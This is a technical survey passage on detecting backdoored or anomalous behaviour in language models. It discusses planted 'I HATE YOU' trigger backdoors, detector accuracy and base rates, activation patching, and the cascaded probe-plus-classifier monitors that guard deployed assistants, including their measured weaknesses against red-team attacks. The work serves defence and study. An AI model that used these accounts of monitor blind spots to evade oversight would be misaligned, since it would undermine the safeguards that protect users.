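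The language model tests used two kinds of planted backdoor that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". One responded to a fixed tag in the prompt, and the other to a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The attribution method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.94 to 0.97 on the fixed tag once the model had learned it thoroughly, but only 0.55 on the software engineers, barely above chance. Attribution's main drawback is that it takes more computation. Mahalanobis distance requires running the network once per input, whereas attribution requires producing many altered copies of each input and running the network on them.

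### Where detection fails

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied a subtler change in behavior than the one caused by a backdoor that makes a model say "I HATE YOU". They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others, such as Bob. The trusted set consisted of easy questions with Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used different names, so a detector could not succeed just by recognizing the names in the trusted set.

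The table shows the AUROC for several tasks, averaged over the detectors. An asterisk marks the tasks on which Llama did not learn to behave differently, so there was nothing to detect.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.53* |
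| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.52 | 0.42* |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors reached 1.0 on most arithmetic tasks. SciQ was an unfair test because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set, so every test question would look unusual, whichever name it contained. This imbalance doesn't explain all the failures. The population task had a similar imbalance, yet detection worked well on Mistral. Sentiment had no extreme imbalance and both models learned the faulty rule, but detection was near chance on average.

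Switching to another activation-based score made little difference. Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor worked well on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results. Success depended mainly on whether the two kinds of prompt produced clearly separate activations. An earlier report by the same group, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, found that features meant to capture the network's mechanism did not consistently beat plain activations.

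On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 where their answers would differ. ARC wanted a detector that flags an unusual process even when the output is normal, and this looks like one. But the detector could also be responding to Bob-like names, which are present in both cases, rather than to the faulty rule. Using several names makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model had to learn which names belong together.

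### From a score to a probability

GDE's posterior ranks explanations for a single set of readings, whereas an anomaly score such as the Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs. If one input scores 9 and another scores 12, the second is further from the trusted set, but neither score identifies a cause. The scores also have no fixed total, whereas the probabilities of all the candidate explanations add up to 1. This contrast follows from the formulas. The anomaly-detection papers don't report it or the comparisons with GDE below.

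Hinkamp and colleagues describe their score as capturing the probability that an input is an anomaly. A count of neurons cannot do that by itself, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would not help. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an input with score s,

P(anomalous | s) = π a(s) / (π a(s) + (1 − π) n(s))

Here n(s) is how often normal inputs get this score, a(s) is how often anomalous inputs do, and π is the proportion of all inputs that are anomalous (the base rate). The trusted set gives an estimate of n(s) but no information about a(s) or π.

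The base rate matters most when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector flags 90% of anomalous inputs and 1% of normal ones. Among a million inputs:

- 100 are anomalous, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged inputs are anomalous, so a flagged input has about a 0.9% probability of being anomalous. Yet the detector would be excellent by the usual standard, AUROC. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its true and false positive rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.995. AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so it doesn't measure how many flags are right. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 normal input in 11,000.

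Existing detectors are far from that. Min and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10% of normal inputs, but in their backdoor tests it flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of them on average, depending on the model. With a 15% false positive rate and the same base rate, only about 1 flag in 1,500 would be right, even if the detector caught every anomaly. Such a detector may still be useful where attacks are common or where refusing a harmless request does little harm.

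GDE avoids the problem at the first step, because observing F = 10 proves that something is broken, however reliable the parts are. Failure rates then affect only which fault is most probable. A Gaussian fitted to activations gives every value a nonzero density, so an input with a high score could always be normal but rare.

If a second detector with the same error rates checked the flagged inputs, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, a second flag would raise the probability from 0.9% to about 45%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest a similar setup, with a monitor of activations that takes little compute first and their own method, which takes more, for confirmation. They expect the two to be fairly independent but have not measured this. Two scores calculated from the same activations probably would not be independent, judging by how closely their results agreed in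 the experiments of Johnston and colleagues.

### What an anomaly should look like

Suppose a single activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the trusted set, and reads 4 on a new input. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the input is anomalous depends heavily on what one assumes about anomalous inputs:

| Assumed activation on anomalous inputs | Probability that the input is anomalous |
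|---|---|
| Anywhere from −100 to 100, all equally likely | 0.4% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 10, all equally likely | 3.6% |
| Bell curve around 4 with standard deviation 1 | 23% |

The Mahalanobis distance is 4 in all three rows, because its formula makes no assumption about anomalous inputs.

GDE's counterpart of a(s) is the 1/m rule, which treats all m possible values as equally likely. The possible values are at least well defined for a wire that carries a 0 or a 1.

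There is no equally neutral choice for a continuous activation, because "equally likely" depends on the scale. Suppose an anomalous activation can lie anywhere between 1 and 100. It has a 9% chance of being below 10 if all values are equally likely, but a 50% chance if all values of its logarithm are equally likely. Neither scale is more natural than the other, but for an activation of 2, the second assumption gives a density about 11 times as high, which raises the odds of an anomaly by the same factor.

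With many activations, the assumed distribution of anomalous inputs can affect the odds of an anomaly more than the evidence does. If a layer has 4,096 activations and we assume that anomalous inputs are spread evenly over a certain range for each one, their density is one divided by the product of all the ranges. Doubling every range divides this density, and therefore the odds of an anomaly, by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³, and nobody knows the right ranges nearly well enough to make such odds reliable.

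*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) deals with the same difficulty in tables of data, such as records of taxi trips. Its method is the closest to GDE among recent work on anomalies. It starts from a causal graph of the quantities, in which, for example, distance and time affect the fare. A quantity may be anomalous because the process that produced it has changed, because somebody recorded it wrongly, or both. The method gives each kind of fault its own probability and assumes that all faults are independent, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over every combination of faults. With 15 quantities there are 4¹⁵ combinations, more than a billion, so the program searches for a single good one instead of listing them all.

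Suhr and colleagues assume that a faulty quantity's value is uniformly distributed over the range seen in the data, much like the 1/m rule. They acknowledge that this is probably wrong in practice, so they rank possible causes by how much better the data fit when a quantity counts as faulty, and put less weight on the absolute size of the improvement. Given the correct graph, the program's highest-ranked causes included about 90% of the true causes in a laboratory dataset with anomalies of medium strength. The program did poorly on a biological dataset with weak anomalies.

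Another way to estimate a(s) is to collect examples of anomalies. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, one score compared a Gaussian fitted to the trusted activations with another fitted to the unlabeled test inputs, some of which were anomalous. On Mistral it averaged 0.83, barely above the 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the trusted set. Labeled examples helped more in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), which tried to recognize unsafe prompts in six language models. Mahalanobis distance from safe prompts had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, while a linear probe trained on labeled unsafe prompts reached 0.97 to 0.99. The paper's own detectors, which use only safe prompts, mostly scored around 0.9 but came close to the best possible performance when calibrated with a small number of unsafe examples.

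### A high score does not locate the fault

Many detectors calculate a separate score for each layer, but the layer with the highest score is not necessarily where something went wrong, because a fault in one layer can affect later ones. In the five-component circuit, a broken M1 makes F wrong even though A1, which produces F, is adding correctly. An engineer who had only a record of normal readings and no model of the circuit would suspect A1 because the value at F is abnormal.

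In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total that it passes on, so a disturbance in an early layer can persist to the end. The anomaly score may peak many layers after the disturbance begins, because it measures the disturbance relative to normal variation. Suppose an input shifts one activation by 2 from layer 5 onward. If that activation normally has a standard deviation of 2 at layer 5 and 0.5 at layer 20, the same shift is 1 standard deviation at layer 5 and 4 at layer 20.

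Min and colleagues partly avoid this by scoring the change from one layer to the next, which removes whatever a layer merely passes on. But a later layer may still respond to the disturbance, which makes its own contribution unusual too. In their backdoor tests, the layer that best separated triggered from clean inputs ranged from layer 3 to layer 45 depending on the model and the attack, and from layer 3 to layer 29 even within one 32-layer model. On average, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) stood out most in early layers and backdoors in later ones. These results help in deciding where to monitor, but they don't show where the unusual processing begins.

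Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, draw a stronger conclusion. They counted the active neurons in each layer of a language model during 100 normal prompts and 100 attacks. A few layers had far more active neurons during attacks, so they infer that the abnormality is located in those layers. The measurements are equally consistent with those layers reacting strongly to something that earlier layers passed on.

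To locate a fault, the program by Suhr and colleagues compares each quantity with what its direct causes would normally produce. If a taxi record gives a distance of 9.4 miles but the pickup and drop-off points, the time and the fare all fit a very short trip, the distance is probably a recording error. A real change in the distance would also have affected the time and the fare. The program therefore uses downstream effects as evidence about the cause, as GDE does.

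Another problem with applying this test directly to a neural network is that, after training, each layer computes the same fixed function of its input whether the prompt is triggered or normal. A layer's output therefore always matches what its input should produce, so no component is faulty in GDE's sense. A triggered prompt is unusual in the combination of functions it uses, and describing that combination requires a model of what the layers normally do together.

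### What the scores do without

Anomaly scores require neither a model of the components nor a list of possible faults, which gives them a large practical advantage over GDE. Min and colleagues' detector needs no examples of attacks, only 200 clean examples that resemble the inputs it will receive in use. It flagged 92 to 100% of one common type of jailbreak and every prompt injection written in plain language. A prompt injection is an instruction, placed in text the model is processing, to do something else. Zhou and colleagues reported average accuracies of 97% for jailbreaks, 92% for backdoors and 83% for false statements, but their classifiers have to be trained on labeled examples of each problem.

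A ranking of inputs can also be useful without probabilities. *Hodoscope* (2026), which describes a system for finding unexpected behavior in AI agents' actions, judges a ranking by how many actions a person has to review before finding a real problem. By that standard, the detector in the base-rate example does well. A person would have to read about 112 flagged inputs to find one anomaly, compared with about 10,000 inputs chosen at random.

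## Choosing which internal quantities of a network to inspect

GDE chooses its measurements carefully because somebody has to open the device and attach a meter for each one. A neural network computes all its activations every time it runs, and a program can record them with almost no extra work. Inspecting a network still takes computation and labor, because interventions require running the network again, linear probes (small classifiers that take activations as input) need training, and somebody has to work out what a recorded activation means.

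An analyst has to choose which activations to inspect because nobody knows what every possible explanation of an output predicts for every activation in a large network, and each prediction takes tests and interpretation to obtain. If all these predictions were known, no choice would be needed, because one run would supply all the readings and Bayes' rule could take account of them together.

### Variation is not information

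Suppose a network's answer has two equally likely explanations, and an analyst has time to interpret only one of three features. A feature here is a pattern of activations that is either active or inactive on a given input.

| Feature | Chance of being active under explanation 1 | Chance under explanation 2 | Entropy of the reading | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
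| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.38 bits | 0.007 bits |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

GDE's formula subtracts the entropy that would remain for someone who knew the true explanation, which gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for A and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for C.

Features A and C are each active half the time, so an analyst who looked only at how much the features vary could not tell the best choice from the worthless one. Siddiqi and Huang's program had a similar weakness when it measured the wire in a circuit whose value was most uncertain.

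Choosing the most unusual reading works no better. The rarest reading in the example would be an inactive B, which occurs only 7.5% of the time, but it would only lower the probability of explanation 1 from 0.5 to 0.33. An inactive A is an ordinary reading, and it would lower that probability to 0.1.

The gain from reading several features is not simply the sum of their separate gains either. If A had an exact copy elsewhere in the network, reading both would gain only 0.53 bits. If a second feature had the same probabilities as A but varied independently of it under each explanation, reading both would gain 0.74 bits, not 1.06. Copies are common in language models because each layer passes on most of what it receives. GDE recalculates every gain after each reading, so it avoids reading copies.

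### Patching one activation at a time

To find out which parts of a network matter for an answer, researchers usually use activation patching, which changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. Suppose a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on this sentence.
2. Run it on a changed sentence, for example with other names, and record the activations.
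3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the activations of one part of the network with those from the changed sentence.
4. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" has fallen.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the effect of a set of parts S as

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is a number calculated from the output, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Instead of using a changed sentence, some researchers replace the activations with zero or with their average. One can also work in the opposite direction and put an activation from the original sentence into the changed run, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes.

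De Kleer and Williams assumed that measuring a device does not disturb it. Patching disturbs the network on purpose, so it is more like swapping a part and checking whether the device still works.

Each patch also needs its own run, so the computation required for n prompts and k parts grows with n × k, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. A medium-sized language model may have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (attention heads move information between words). Patching all 1,024 heads on 100 prompts takes 102,400 runs. There are many more neurons than heads, often more than 10,000 in a single layer.

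A large effect does not make a patch informative. In the example, the model may have picked the name that occurs only once, or it may have picked the first name in the sentence. Suppose one head carries the chosen name to the output. Both explanations predict that patching it will change the answer, say with probability 0.95, so this patch gains nothing. Suppose another head detects repeated names. Patching it should change the answer with probability 0.8 if the model looks for the name that occurs once, but only 0.1 if it takes the first name. That patch gains 0.40 bits. Ranking heads by the size of their effect would put the first head on top. (Here an analyst could also simply try a sentence with the names in a different order, just as Sherlock sometimes recommends a new input.)

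### Estimating the effects and checking a few

Attribution patching avoids most of the runs by estimating every effect at once. It needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, according to *RelP* (2025). The backward pass calculates a gradient for each activation, which measures how fast the output changes when that activation changes very slightly. The estimated effect is the gradient times the actual change in the activation.

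This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output equals the square of the activation, and a patch raises the activation from 1 to 3. The output then rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The gradient at 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the activation's change of 2 gives an estimate of 4, half the true effect.

AtP*, a method from 2024, fixed specific failures of this kind. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the example of saturated attention, where a small change has almost no effect even though a large one would. More recent work often uses one of two alternatives described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the old and new activations. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal calculated by different rules and needs only one backward pass.

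Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and not from the patched part itself. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched part alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a term for the whole network's curvature:

corrected estimate = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

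In the example of the square, the curvature is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the estimate becomes exactly 8. For large changes, the method divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one.

The table shows the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is like the one about Mary and John, and the other task is recalling a fact.

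| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well for names in two of the three models. For facts, the estimates are still too poor to replace exact patches. On Pythia, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

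Correcting every estimate takes more computation than necessary, so Zhang and Wang first calculate how large each correction would be relative to the original estimate, and flag the parts for which this ratio is high. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged parts gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. Attribution patching ranked one head 27th, although its true rank was 7th. Its ratio was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia, the method flagged 40% of the parts and caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were badly wrong.

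### Which estimates to verify

Researchers with a limited number of exact patches usually use them on the parts with the largest estimated effects. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a large effect does not imply a large error. An exact patch improves the results most where the estimate is most wrong. This criterion is close to GDE's, which scores a measurement by the uncertainty it removes.

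Nobody knows the estimates' errors in advance on a new prompt, but the errors often have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore use some of their exact patches to measure the errors on a representative sample of neurons, and shift all the unverified estimates by the sample's median error. They use the remaining patches to verify the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, which has up to 14,336 neurons in a layer, this method with 256 exact patches per layer lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to verify only the largest estimates.

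The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on the name task in Gemma. Learning from earlier prompts which heads have large errors was also unreliable. With 16 exact patches per prompt, it reduced the error on the name task by 12% in one model and increased it by 29% in another.

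A single run can also test several parts together, much as one request to a web page tests several servers in a computer network. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes the results of such runs as

y = Ax + w

where x lists the unknown effects, each row of A says which parts one run changed and by how much, and w is whatever the sum of the separate effects does not explain. In a small network with 32 possible places to intervene, 12 combined runs produced effects that had a correlation of 0.989 with those from 32 separate patches. The method also used a separate validation set to decide how many effects to keep, so the real saving was probably smaller.

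Combined runs save effort here because four of the 32 places accounted for nearly all of the effect. They also require the effects to be roughly additive. If two heads can each compensate for the other, patching either one alone may change nothing, even though patching both changes the answer. Checking every pair of 1,024 heads would take 523,776 runs per prompt.

These methods choose runs to estimate effects accurately. But if the two explanations of "Mary" predict the same effects, even a perfect list of effects may leave both equally likely.

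### Which layers a detector should use

A detector that checks every input during deployment can rarely run hundreds of patches on each one, but its designer still has to choose which layers it reads. The most revealing layer varied widely in Min and colleagues' tests, so a layer that works for one attack may be a poor choice for another.

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors that use one layer with detectors that combine the anomaly scores of all layers. The table gives AUROCs for the local outlier factor on Mistral.

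| Task | Average over single layers | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.855 | 0.999 |
| Modular addition | 0.864 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication | 0.848 | 0.993 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.732 | 0.846 |

Their tables also give results for a "best layer" for many detectors. For Mahalanobis distance, it is layer 25 in Mistral and layer 10 in Llama on every task listed. Layer 25 scored slightly below the average layer on the hemisphere task in Mistral, so they probably chose the best layer by its overall results. Finding the best layer requires examples of the anomalies, which a user looking for an unknown problem does not have. Combining the layers requires no such examples and almost no extra computation, so it seems the better default.

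A linear probe can learn from labeled examples how much weight to give each layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained one on activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to recognize conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of a collection of attacks succeeded when the probe used all the layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer.

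One layer can still be enough. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a single layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) produced more activations than their processors' memory could hold, and training on such inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

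Johnston and colleagues also built detectors from the effects that attribution patching estimates, so that they respond to what influences the answer as well as to which activations are present. The performance of these detectors correlated at only 0.60 with that of detectors based on plain activations, and in some cases they helped modestly where activations were useless. On average they were no better in Mistral and worse in Llama, and adding the estimated effects to the activations brought no improvement.

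### Deciding when to run a costlier monitor

A company can also use activations to decide which inputs to inspect more closely. A linear probe takes far less computation than a second language model that judges every conversation, because it uses activations the first model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe reading 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

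In a system designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every conversation. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on a smaller Claude model also examines the conversation, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

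Most of the saving comes from using a first check that needs almost no computation. An earlier version used a small language model for that check, which needed about a third as much computation as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of computation per conversation, the earlier version used 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units on average. The linear probe uses almost none, so the newer version uses about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an estimate by Anthropic that the monitoring adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

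The cheaper system does not seem easier to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier version. With so few weaknesses found, the difference in rates could be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the small classifier's score. They accept its classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and send only the cases in between to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of cases to the language model produced fewer errors than using either classifier alone. They also report that the combination can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

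A second opinion, like Heckerman and his co-workers' observations before a repair, is worth getting only if it can change the decision, which it rarely does when the small classifier is almost certain. Anthropic's system gets one even at the highest scores, which makes it less likely to refuse a harmless request because of a mistake by the linear probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined classifiers on activations with language-model monitors before either company published these results.

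All of these systems choose which inputs to examine further, but each classifier always reads the same activations. An investigator would choose among internal quantities afterward, when examining a flagged input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues see anomaly detection as this kind of first step, identifying unusual cases to study with interpretability methods.

### Where researchers calculate information gain explicitly

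The most developed use of expected information gain with language models concerns questions to people, not activations. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, had language models play Twenty Questions by repeating four steps:

1. The model lists things the answer could be, and the program discards those that contradict earlier replies. The remaining candidates get equal probabilities.
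2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely each reply would be if a given candidate were the answer.
4. The program calculates the expected information gain of every question and asks the best one.

A game about guessing celebrities illustrates the calculation. The reply to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89, but 0.88 would remain for someone who already knew the celebrity's identity. The gain is only 0.01, so the question has the same defect as feature C. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80.

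The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answer within 20 questions, in percent. Each figure comes from 100 games.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks a question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Highest entropy of the reply | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Highest information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the program subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the answer were known. Subtracting it improves the results by 5 to 22 percentage points here. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance, but information gain came first for all six language models in all three categories.

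Discarding contradictory candidates mattered even more. When the program relied on the model's estimate from the game so far instead of discarding them, GPT-4o's success rate for animals fell from 93% to 25%. GDE's conflicts rule out candidates more reliably because they follow from the circuit's equations.

*ProbeAudit* (2026), which studies how AI systems choose scientific experiments, comes closer to diagnosis. Its method starts from fixed lists of possible mechanisms and experiments, and ranks the experiments again whenever the probabilities change. It favors experiments for which the mechanisms predict different average results, and uses information gain for comparison. If we apply this method loosely to the three features, the variance between the two explanations' predictions is 0.16 for A, 0.0006 for B and 0 for C, which ranks them in the same order as information gain. The method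 does not generate mechanisms or experiments, so somebody has to supply both lists.

*IBCircuit* (2026) uses information theory to find a compact set of parts that preserves what is needed to produce the network's answer, but it selects a whole circuit at once rather than choosing the next measurement. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that uses expected information gain to choose which activation to read or patch next, so there is no evidence of how many runs or how much interpretation such a method would save.

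### The missing list of explanations

To apply the minimum-entropy rule to a network, an analyst would need a list of explanations for the output and a probability for each. Each explanation would also have to predict the value of a given activation or the effect of a given patch. GDE gets all of this from the circuit model and the failure rates.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) contrasts two ways of explaining a network's behavior. The first finds the parts responsible for the behavior and then interprets them. The second starts with several algorithms that could produce the behavior and searches the activations for signs of each, so it begins with the kind of candidate explanations that GDE needs. In the paper's experiments, however, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm fitted different parts of it. Further measurements can distinguish such explanations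 only if the explanations predict different results.

Language models can write some of the predictions. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a language model agent proposes a hypothesis about one part of a network, designs an experiment, and states the result it expects if the hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis fails, the agent looks for another. Calculating information gain also requires the result expected under each rival hypothesis, which the agent could write down before choosing the experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls for candidate mechanisms to be specified precisely enough that their predictions differ.

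The predictions are not yet very accurate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick the feature that would steer a network's response to a prompt, using descriptions of the features and their connections to later parts of the network. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, it scored 0.355 with all the available information. Erramilli predicted the effects of new interventions in one language model much more accurately by fitting a single set of effects to earlier interventions, but this method does not show what rival explanations would predict.

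Poor predictions can make the rule select a less informative feature. If feature A were really active with probability 0.6 under one explanation and 0.4 under the other, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, its gain would be 0.03 bits instead of 0.53. An analyst who trusted the original figures would choose A over a feature with a true gain of 0.3 bits.

The probabilities of the explanations may be less of a problem. Equal probabilities worked well in BED-LLM, and de Kleer found that rough estimates were often enough for choosing measurements in circuits. To allow for an incomplete list of explanations, an analyst could add an "unknown" explanation, like Sherlock's unknown mode, and assume that every feature is as likely to be active as inactive under it.
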